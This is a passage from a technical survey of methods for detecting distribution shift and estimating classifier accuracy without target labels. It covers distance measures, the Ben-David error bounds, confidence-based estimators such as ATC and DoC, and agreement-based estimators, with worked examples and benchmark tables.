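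$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(u,u')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,u).$$

If source and target have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. If they differ, cases tend to resemble others from their own dataset more than cases from the other one, so the total is positive.

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, because moving an object slightly to the left changes most pixel values but not what the picture shows. Researchers therefore often run each image through the classifier and record the activations of its second-to-last layer, a long list of numbers that the network uses to choose a label. The Fréchet distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers in the two datasets:

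$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

Any difference that leaves the means and covariances alone has no effect on it.

A different approach is to train a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases, then test it on cases held out from its training. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guessing. An engineer can also look at the cases it most confidently assigns to the target, which often reveals what has changed.

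In the factory example, the share of vibrating machines rose from 60% to 84%. With equal numbers of source and target machines, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KS statistic | Cumulative shares of one feature | 0.24 |
| PSI | Shares in each bin | 0.30 |
| MMD, with the product $xx'$ as kernel | Average similarity within and between datasets | 0.24 |
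| Fréchet distance, on the sensor reading itself | Means and covariances | 0.07 |
| Source-versus-target classifier | Whether a classifier can separate the datasets | 62% correct |

The PSI is above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, so it would trigger an alarm whether the model's accuracy had fallen 3 points through covariate shift or risen 8 points through label shift.

### Distance and accuracy can disagree completely

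Suppose a manufacturer's model predicts which of two suppliers will charge less for a part, and it is right for 80% of parts. Then the suppliers swap price lists. The manufacturer orders the same parts as before, so the input distribution does not change. The KS statistic, the PSI, the MMD and the Fréchet distance are all zero, apart from sampling noise, and a source-versus-target classifier does no better than chance. But every prediction that would have been right before the swap is now wrong, and vice versa, so accuracy drops to 20%.

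For the opposite case, suppose prices stay as they were and each record also contains an order number. The model doesn't use it, and it doesn't affect which supplier is cheaper. Order numbers increase over time, so every target number is higher than every source number. The KS statistic for this feature is 1, its maximum, and a classifier can separate source from target perfectly, but the model's accuracy is still 80%.

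The second example needs both conditions. If high order numbers coincided with a rise in the price of steel, and steel made up more of one supplier's costs, the better supplier for a given part could change over time. The model would then lose accuracy because of a variable it never uses.

An engineer can leave the order number out of the comparison, but it is much harder to leave out the irrelevant activations of an image network, because nobody knows which ones matter for accuracy.

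A separate problem is that tests on large samples can detect changes that may be too small to matter. Suppose the share of vibrating machines had risen from 60% to only 61%, which under covariate shift would lower the accuracy of the factory's model by about 0.1 points. With 1,000 machines in each sample, this difference is less than half its standard error, and a test would almost certainly miss it. With 100,000 in each, it is 4.6 standard errors, and the p-value is about 5 in a million. Such a small p-value is strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. The PSI avoids this particular problem because it stays near 0.0004 however many machines the factory measures.

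### How well tests detect shift

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many ways of detecting shift in images, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They altered the test sets by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by removing images of one class, and by making adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier fail. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered test set and recorded how often it found the shift at the 5% significance level, over five random splits of the data.

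Most of the detectors compress each image to a short list of numbers and then run a test on those numbers. One takes the classifier's ten class probabilities for each image, runs a KS test on each class and applies the Bonferroni correction. The idea comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola's work on label shift. When label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the inputs have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would also work for other shifts.

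| Detector | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on the output of an untrained compressing network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The classifier's own probabilities worked best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. They are also convenient to use because a deployed classifier already produces them. The source-versus-target classifier did badly with few images because it needs half of them for training. MMD becomes computationally demanding as samples grow, so Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 images for it.

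The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 10,000 images, the KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected every case of strong noise, but only 10% of the cases of weak noise and 70% of the cases in which images of the digit or object in class 0 were missing. Tests on compressed images can also miss a shift because different sets of images can have the same compressed form. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such shifts are probably rare unless someone is trying to evade the detector.

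Some of the shifts they found did not lower accuracy. In COIL-100, a collection of 100 objects photographed from all sides, they put the views from 0 to 175 degrees in the source and those from 180 to 355 degrees in the target. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

They also found a shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split of one collection. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This difference is no reason to stop using the MNIST test set to measure accuracy, as researchers have done for decades.

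To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this approximated target accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images in the sample. But the selection is deliberately unrepresentative. If a tenth of the target images are badly blurred and the rest are normal, the method will mostly pick blurred ones, and the model's accuracy on them could be much lower than on the target as a whole.

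### A ceiling on the target error

The bound in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* already links distance and error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a tighter version for classifiers with two labels. Let $H$ be a set of classifiers, for example all linear rules on the given features, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the source and target error rates of a classifier $h$ in $H$. Then

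$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is known from labelled source data. The $H\Delta H$-divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is a distance between the source inputs $D_S$ and the target inputs $D_T$. To compute it, take two classifiers in $H$ and find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in $H$:

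$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|P_{D_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-P_{D_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\bigr|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error from the earlier bound. If $h^*$ is the classifier in $H$ that achieves it, $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

To prove the bound, let $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ be the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

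Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues chose this distance because it ignores differences that no pair of classifiers in $H$ could reveal. A distance that counts every possible difference between two distributions would make the bound looser, and it cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples. The $H\Delta H$-divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the best such classifier of the right type has an error rate $e$ on equal numbers of source and target cases, the divergence is $2(1-2e)$. In the factory, $e$ is 38% and the divergence is 0.48. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation to be feasible, so in practice people train an ordinary one. Its higher error rate tends to make the estimated divergence too low, and the computed ceiling may then be too low as well.

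$\lambda$ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data because it includes the target error of $h^*$. In the factory example, the sensor readings are identical under both shifts, but $\lambda$ is 0.43 under covariate shift and 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32 under label shift. When the suppliers swap price lists, every classifier's target error is 1 minus its source error, so $\lambda=1$. The distance is zero, so only $\lambda$ reflects the shift. The bound still holds, but it limits the target error only to 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2, or 120%.

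Even if $\lambda$ were known, the bound would give only a maximum error. For the factory under covariate shift, the earlier version of the bound, which counts the whole divergence instead of half, puts this maximum above 100%. The tighter version gives 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.43 = 0.87, while the true error is 0.23. In the order-number example, if $H$ includes rules that split cases by order number, half the divergence is 1 and the maximum is again above 100%, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

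Estimating the divergence from samples loosens the bound further. With $m$ unlabelled cases from each side, Ben-David and colleagues add a term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

for a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in $H$ are. Linear rules on nine features have $d=10$. With 10,000 cases from each side and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 0.57. Image networks are far more flexible than that.

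### Fitting the link on synthetic test sets

A more practical idea is to learn the relationship between distance and accuracy from examples. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treated each dataset as a single data point, with its Fréchet distance from the training data as the input and the classifier's accuracy on it as the output. They needed many labelled datasets for this, so they made them from one labelled set of images by cutting out the objects, putting them on new backgrounds and applying three of six transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The objects kept their labels, so they could measure the classifier's true accuracy on each new dataset.

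They made 3,000 datasets of digits from MNIST and 1,600 datasets of photographs of 12 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. On these synthetic datasets, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with lower accuracy.

Deng and Zheng then fitted two models to predict accuracy. The first was a linear model that used only the Fréchet distance, and the second was a small neural network that also used the mean of the image features and a summary of their covariance. They tested both on five real datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent.

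| Real test set | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Caltech is a real case like the order-number example. Its photographs show a single prominent object on a plain background, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the crowded scenes in COCO. Because the Fréchet distance is large, the straight line predicts an accuracy almost 14 points too low. The neural network does better, probably because the mean features indicate the direction of the shift as well as its size. Deng and Zheng suggest that some of the network's training datasets also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

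The neural network is the better of the two models, and it relies less on distance alone. However, it needed many more training datasets, and larger ones, than the linear model, which worked well with as few as 50.

Deng and Zheng also tried a much simpler method, which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions with a confidence above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, its typical error on the three sets of photographs was 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the neural network. On the digits, the same threshold gave an error of 18 points, compared with 1.5 for the network. They had no way of choosing a good threshold without labels.

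Five real datasets are too few to establish how well the approach works in general. Deng and Zheng also state its main assumption, that the transformations used to make the synthetic datasets resemble the changes in the real ones. If a target dataset contained entirely new classes, their models would still produce an accuracy estimate, but the estimate would be wrong.

### Distances against the difference of confidences

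Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested that assumption by fitting the regression on one kind of shift and applying it to others. They used classifiers with 12 different network designs, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each classifier, they fitted a line to predict the fall in accuracy from a distance between datasets, using images with one group of synthetic corruptions, such as noise, fog and snow. They then predicted the fall on three other groups of images. The first had different synthetic corruptions, such as blurring. The second contained six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renderings. The third was ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong.

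Their own proposal uses the model's confidence in place of a distance between inputs. The difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on the source minus the average confidence on the target:

$$\mathrm{DoC}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s}\Bigl[\max_k f_k(x)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\Bigl[\max_k f_k(x)\Bigr],$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 90% on the source, and an average confidence of 82% on the target. The average confidence by itself suggests a target accuracy of 82%, higher than on the source. The DoC is 8 points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy gives 72%. This is right if the model is overconfident by the same 10 points on both datasets. The regression version instead learns how many points of accuracy usually go with each point of confidence.

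Unlike the distances, the DoC can be negative. If the target cases are easier and the model is more confident about them, the DoC is negative and the predicted accuracy goes up.

The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Other synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
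| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Regression on Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Regression on MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Regression on source-versus-target classifier (AUC) | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| DoC without regression | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Regression on DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

AUC here measures how well the source-versus-target classifier ranks target images above source images. On the other synthetic shifts, the Fréchet distance and the DoC perform almost equally well. On natural shifts, the error of the Fréchet regression triples, and all three regressions on distances do worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Tests on synthetic shifts alone would not have shown this. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) later reported a similar gap using a richer description of each dataset, with errors as low as 1.28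 points on synthetically corrupted images but always above 7 on a collection of real test sets.

The source-versus-target classifier shows why a high correlation is not enough to predict accuracy reliably. Its scores correlated more closely with the fall in accuracy across the natural shifts than the Fréchet distance or MMD did. But the line that fits the natural shifts differs from the one that fits the synthetic shifts, and only the synthetic line can be fitted before deployment. Guillory and colleagues conclude that the regression overfitted to the synthetic shifts. For another score based on the same classifier, the average error on ImageNet-A was 111 percentage points, which is possible only because a straight line can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

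The DoC had a larger error than average confidence on two kinds of blur, and it helped little with classifiers whose training already included synthetic corruptions. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on natural shifts and tested them on synthetic ones, the Fréchet distance gave smaller errors, at 5.6 and 4.5 points on the two synthetic groups against 7.0 and 9.6 for the DoC. The results still favour the DoC for predicting from artificial shifts to real ones, the direction that matters most in practice.

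Like any label-free measure, the DoC also misses pure concept shift. It is zero, for example, when the two suppliers swap price lists. On ImageNet-A, where the model is often confidently wrong, the estimate has an error of almost 39 points, too large to be useful.

### New subpopulations

Garg and colleagues found that the fitted link also fails under a less extreme kind of shift. They used BREEDS, a group of datasets that combine related ImageNet classes into broader ones. If the task is to recognise bears, for example, some species might appear in the training data and others only in the target, so the target contains new subpopulations with the same label.

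For LIVING-17, which contains 17 broad classes of animals, they fitted a line to predict true accuracy from the DoC estimate, using corrupted and newly collected images of the familiar subpopulations. They then applied the line to the new subpopulations. The regression reduced the average error from 24.41 to 13.26 points. Average Thresholded Confidence, which needs labels only from the source, had an error of 10.22 points without regression.

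The regression therefore helped considerably, but the relationship it learned did not hold for the new animals. When Garg and colleagues plotted the estimates against the true accuracies, familiar and new subpopulations lay along clearly different lines.

The comparison was closer on the other three BREEDS datasets. The regression had an error of 8.6 points on ENTITY-13 and 12.3 on ENTITY-30, against 8.0 and 10.2 for Average Thresholded Confidence. On NONLIVING-26, which contains objects instead of animals, the regression had a slightly lower error, 18.1 points against 19.4. Errors this large would make either method unreliable for deciding whether to keep a model in service.

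Garg and colleagues also object that regression requires labelled datasets that have shifted in roughly the way the target will, so a team has to know a good deal about the change before it happens. A team with a photograph classifier can reasonably guess that blur and bad weather will occur. But if the classifier encounters a species that nobody thought to photograph, the team has no dataset for fitting the right regression line.

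## Average Thresholded Confidence on image and text benchmarks

Deng and Zheng found that the share of predictions above a fixed confidence threshold could estimate accuracy well on photographs, but they could not choose the threshold without target labels. Garg and colleagues choose the threshold using source data. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), needs only the deployed model, a labelled validation sample from the source and unlabelled target cases.

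### The algorithm

The first step is to choose a score $s(x)$ that tends to be higher when the model is right. Garg and colleagues try maximum confidence, which is the largest probability the model gives to any label, and negative entropy, $\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x)$, which also takes the other probabilities into account. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second counts as less certain. With only two labels, both scores rank cases in the same order and lead to the same estimate.

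Next, measure the model's error on the validation data and find the threshold $t$ for which the share of validation cases below it equals that error:

$$P_s\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr)=P_s\bigl(\hat y(x)\neq y\bigr).$$

The estimated target error is then the share of target cases below the same threshold, $P_t(s(x)<t)$.

Suppose a model is right on the validation cases with confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.64, and wrong on those with 0.91, 0.71 and 0.55. Its error is 30%, so ATC needs a threshold with three of the ten confidences below it, such as 0.75. Ten target cases have confidences of 0.97, 0.92, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.73, 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.51. Five are below 0.75, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 50%, down from 70% on the validation cases. Using the average target confidence as the estimate would give 74%, and subtracting the drop in average confidence from the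 validation accuracy would give 62.5%.

The threshold does not have to sort right predictions from wrong ones perfectly. In the validation sample, the wrong prediction at 0.91 is above it and the right one at 0.64 is below it, and these two mistakes cancel.

Ten cases are far too few in practice. Any threshold between 0.71 and 0.79 fits the validation data, and the estimated target error ranges from 40% to 60% depending on which one is chosen. Garg and colleagues prove a bound on how far the estimate for the source distribution itself can be from the true error. With 10,000 validation cases, the two are within about 3 percentage points of each other with 95% probability.

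They also test each method after temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a network by dividing its logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by a constant chosen on source validation data. This can change ATC's estimate only when there are more than two labels, because with two it doesn't change how the cases are ranked by confidence.

### Errors on the benchmarks

The image benchmarks include ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 95 synthetically corrupted test sets (19 corruptions at five strengths), and MNIST and the four BREEDS datasets. ImageNet's natural shifts are newly collected photographs and sketches. Four more datasets come from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. Two of these contain images: FMoW has satellite images from later years and different regions, and RxRx1 has microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. The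 other two contain text. On Amazon reviews, the model predicts star ratings for reviews by new reviewers. On CivilComments, it flags toxic comments, and the target sets are comments that mention particular groups, such as Muslims or women.

Garg and colleagues used DenseNet121 and ResNet50 for most image benchmarks, a small fully connected network for MNIST, and DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019, for text. The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points after recalibration. Its image results are for DenseNet121, except on MNIST. "Disagreement" is the share of target cases on which two separately trained networks give different answers.

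| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
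| FMoW | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| RxRx1 | 4.84 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| CivilComments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| LIVING-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.24 | 10.26 |
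| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

Average Thresholded Confidence had an error of 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts, which is very low for a method that uses no target labels. The error with ResNet50 was similar, at 0.73 points. On synthetic ImageNet shifts, recalibration helped the maximum-confidence version, but it raised the error of the version that did best on natural shifts from 2.61 to 4.89 points. A monitoring team without target labels would have no direct way to tell which version to trust.

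Garg and colleagues describe ATC as two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On the WILDS datasets, which are closest to ordinary deployments, it was only 1.1 to 1.6 times as accurate as the best competing method. The comparison omits the simplest baseline, which is to assume that accuracy has not changed. All the confidence-based methods had small errors on Amazon reviews, possibly because accuracy hardly changed there.

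ATC does worst on new subpopulations, although it still beats the other methods. Garg and colleagues trained the LIVING-17 and Nonliving-26 networks from scratch, because networks pretrained on ImageNet would already have seen the animals and objects that were meant to be new. ATC's error on the new subpopulations of Nonliving-26 is 18.26 points. Part of this error reflects a general difficulty with the dataset, since ATC is off by about 10 points even on familiar subpopulations. On LIVING-17, most of the error appears only when the animals are new.

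### One reliable feature and one spurious feature

Garg and colleagues use a toy model from Nagarajan and colleagues to explain why the threshold often carries over. The model has a reliable feature, which always indicates the right label, and a spurious one, which tends to occur with that label in the source data. In a chest X-ray, the reliable feature might be a shadow on the lung, and the spurious one a marker that the source hospital mostly puts on scans of ill patients.

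Let the label be +1 or −1. The reliable feature $x_r$ has the same sign as the label, and its magnitude is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 1.1. The spurious feature $x_{sp}$ is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of source cases. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of $z=x_r+0.4\,x_{sp}$, with a confidence that rises with $|z|$. The classifier would make no errors if it ignored $x_{sp}$, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed that training on a finite sample typically gives the spurious feature some weight.

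When the spurious feature matches the label, the classifier is always right and $|z|$ is at least 0.5. When it does not match, the classifier is wrong if $|x_r|$ is below 0.4, which happens in 30% of mismatched cases. The source error is therefore 0.2 × 30% = 6%. The least confident 6% of source cases are the mismatched ones with $|x_r|$ between 0.25 and 0.55, again 30% of mismatched cases, so the threshold is $|z|=0.15$.

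If the spurious feature matches the label in only half of the target cases, the true error rises to 0.5 × 30% = 15%. The share of cases below the threshold is also 0.5 × 30% = 15%, so ATC estimates the error correctly. It does so for every other proportion too, because the shift changes the proportion of mismatched cases but not what they look like. In a simulation of this kind, ATC followed the true accuracy closely, while average confidence, the difference of confidences and disagreement failed because the classifier was badly calibrated.

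The source sample has to contain enough mismatched cases to set the threshold. With 10,000 source cases, 20% of them mismatched, the theorem bounds the estimation error at about 5 points with 95% probability. If only 5% are mismatched, the bound is about 10 points.

A change in the reliable feature can make ATC overestimate accuracy. Suppose shadows are fainter in the target, so that the size of $x_r$ varies only between 0.1 and 0.4, while the spurious feature still matches the label in 80% of cases. The model now misclassifies every mismatched case, so its true accuracy is 80%. But only half of the mismatched cases are below the threshold, so ATC estimates 90%.

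Garg and colleagues state that shrinking the range makes the estimate too high. In this example, a mild reduction does not bias the estimate. If the upper end falls from 1.1 to 0.6, 60% of mismatched cases are wrong and 60% are below the threshold. The bias begins once the upper end drops below 0.55, because the range then loses cases that are right but below the threshold, which had been offsetting the cases that are wrong but above it.

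### The assumption about confidence

This cancellation is the hidden assumption of ATC in general. Predictions that are wrong and below the threshold count towards both the estimated and the true error, so the difference between the two is

$$\text{estimated error}-\text{true error}=P_t(\text{right},\,s<t)-P_t(\text{wrong},\,s\ge t).$$

The choice of $t$ makes the two terms on the right equal on the source. ATC's estimate is correct on the target exactly when they are equal there too. Roughly, this requires confidence to keep the same relation to correctness, which is different from staying calibrated.

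Suppose the model used by the company with long-standing and new customers is perfectly calibrated before and after the shift, with confidence spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 for long-standing customers and between 0.65 and 0.75 for new ones. The source error is 14%, so ATC sets the threshold at 0.72, and 70% of new customers fall below it. When new customers grow from 20% to 60% of the total, 42% of all customers fall below the threshold. ATC then estimates an accuracy of 58%, but the true accuracy and the average confidence are both 78%. ATC probably does better than average confidence on the benchmarks because networks there become overconfident after a shift, which favors a method whose estimate falls faster.

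ATC makes the opposite error, overestimating accuracy, when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of familiar animals correctly, and half of the target images show a new species. The classifier gives every image of this species a confidence above the threshold, but gets only 30% of them right. The images below the threshold all show familiar animals and make up 10% of the total. ATC therefore estimates that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, when it has actually fallen to 55%.

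### Disagreement between networks

Comparing the predictions of several models can also provide an estimate. Jiang and colleagues proposed training two networks on the same data with different random seeds and using how often their predictions disagree on the target data as the estimated error.

Disagreement between such networks can estimate their error. In a large group of them, let $q_k$ be the share that predict label $k$ for some case. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. If the true label is also $k$ with probability $q_k$, a network picked at random is wrong with the same probability. For example, if 80% of the networks predict one label and 20% another, both probabilities are 32%. The match requires the whole group to be calibrated on the target. If the networks all learn the same mistake from the same training data, they agree on a wrong label,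 so their disagreement understates their error.

In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found average errors of 15 to 34 points with this method. They suspect that their two networks were too alike, because they fine-tuned both from the same pretrained weights and varied only the order of the training data. This could also explain the error of almost 18 points on Amazon reviews. However, the ImageNet networks of Garg and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, and disagreement did much better there.

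*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement in a way that does not require calibration. Miller and colleagues had earlier shown that when many models are plotted by source accuracy and target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues made the same plot for pairs of networks, using each pair's agreement on source data and on target data. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. The agreement line requires no labels, so it can stand in for the accuracy line.

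Both plots use the probit scale, which replaces each percentage $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on the standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. After fitting the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to the agreements, one reads off a network's target accuracy from

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_t)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_s)+b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected imitation of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% source accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, which the line converts to 1.205, a predicted target accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. For CIFAR-10.2, another imitation, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%, so the two lines may not match closely even when both fit well.

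A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the particular network's target agreement. Each pair of networks gives an equation for the average of their two target accuracies on the probit scale, and least squares finds the individual accuracies that best fit all the equations. ALine-D requires at least three networks. Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other datasets below. The table gives errors in percentage points. The $R^2$ in its last column measures how well a line fits the agreements, where 1 is a perfect fit.

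| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement | $R^2$ of agreement line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 | 0.993 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 | 0.424 |

In the last two rows, the linear relationship does not hold. On Camelyon17, networks with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, and the agreements were just as scattered. Users can check how well the agreement line fits without labels, so a poor fit serves as a warning that ATC does not provide. Baek and colleagues report that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where there is no linear relationship, but on iWildCam plain average confidence had a slightly lower error than ALine-D,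 at 4.46 points.

Even a good linear fit does not guarantee a correct accuracy estimate. When the two suppliers swap price lists, every pair of networks agrees as often as before. The agreement points then lie exactly on the line with slope 1 and intercept 0, which wrongly implies that accuracy has not changed.

The method is also largely limited to neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older models often have an accuracy line and an agreement line with different slopes and intercepts. This rules out many of the models that banks and insurers use on tabular data. The need for many networks is less of an obstacle, because versions saved during a single training run can be used instead. With these, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

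### Estimators since 2022

Later methods outperform ATC on many image benchmarks, often by also considering how the predictions are distributed over the labels. Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), from Lu and colleagues, matches the target cases' predicted probabilities to the source labels so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. It reports half this average as the estimated error. For example, the distance from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to the label (1, 0, 0) is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which gives an error of 0.2.

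Suppose two labels are equally common in the source, and a model outputs (0.9, 0.1) for 80% of target cases and (0.1, 0.9) for the other 20%. Average confidence implies an error of 10%. COT must assign half of the cases to each label, so 30% of all cases move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1), and the estimate becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. This is an improvement if the model has started to overpredict the first label, but 10% may be right if that label has become more common. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the label proportions have not changed.

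On synthetic corruptions, COT had an average error of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 and 5.1 for ATC. COT needs more data than ATC, with at least ten target cases per label and preferably 2,000 in total. Lu and colleagues did not test natural shifts, and they describe the method as largely heuristic.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, address overconfidence that arises when softmax converts logits to probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which magnifies any error in it. For example, it converts logits of 4, 2 and 0 to probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. MaNo replaces $e^q$ with $1+q+q^2/2$ when the softmax probabilities are, on average, close to uniform, which Xie and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. The same logits then give 0.68, 0.26 and 0.05. The final score is the fourth root of the average fourth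 power of all these probabilities. It rises with accuracy but is not itself an accuracy, so estimating accuracy still requires fitting a line on labelled datasets. Xie and colleagues compared MaNo with 11 other methods on 12 benchmarks and reported that it consistently did better, including on natural shifts.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) later compared 12 scores, and the nuclear norm did best overall, ahead of MaNo. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the matrix that lists the predicted probabilities for every target case. It is high only when the predictions are confident and use all the labels. With ten labels, the scaled score is 1 for fully confident predictions spread evenly over the labels, 0.32 if the model confidently predicts the same label every time, and 0.1 if it gives every label the same probability. The table shows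 the average $R^2$ with true accuracy.

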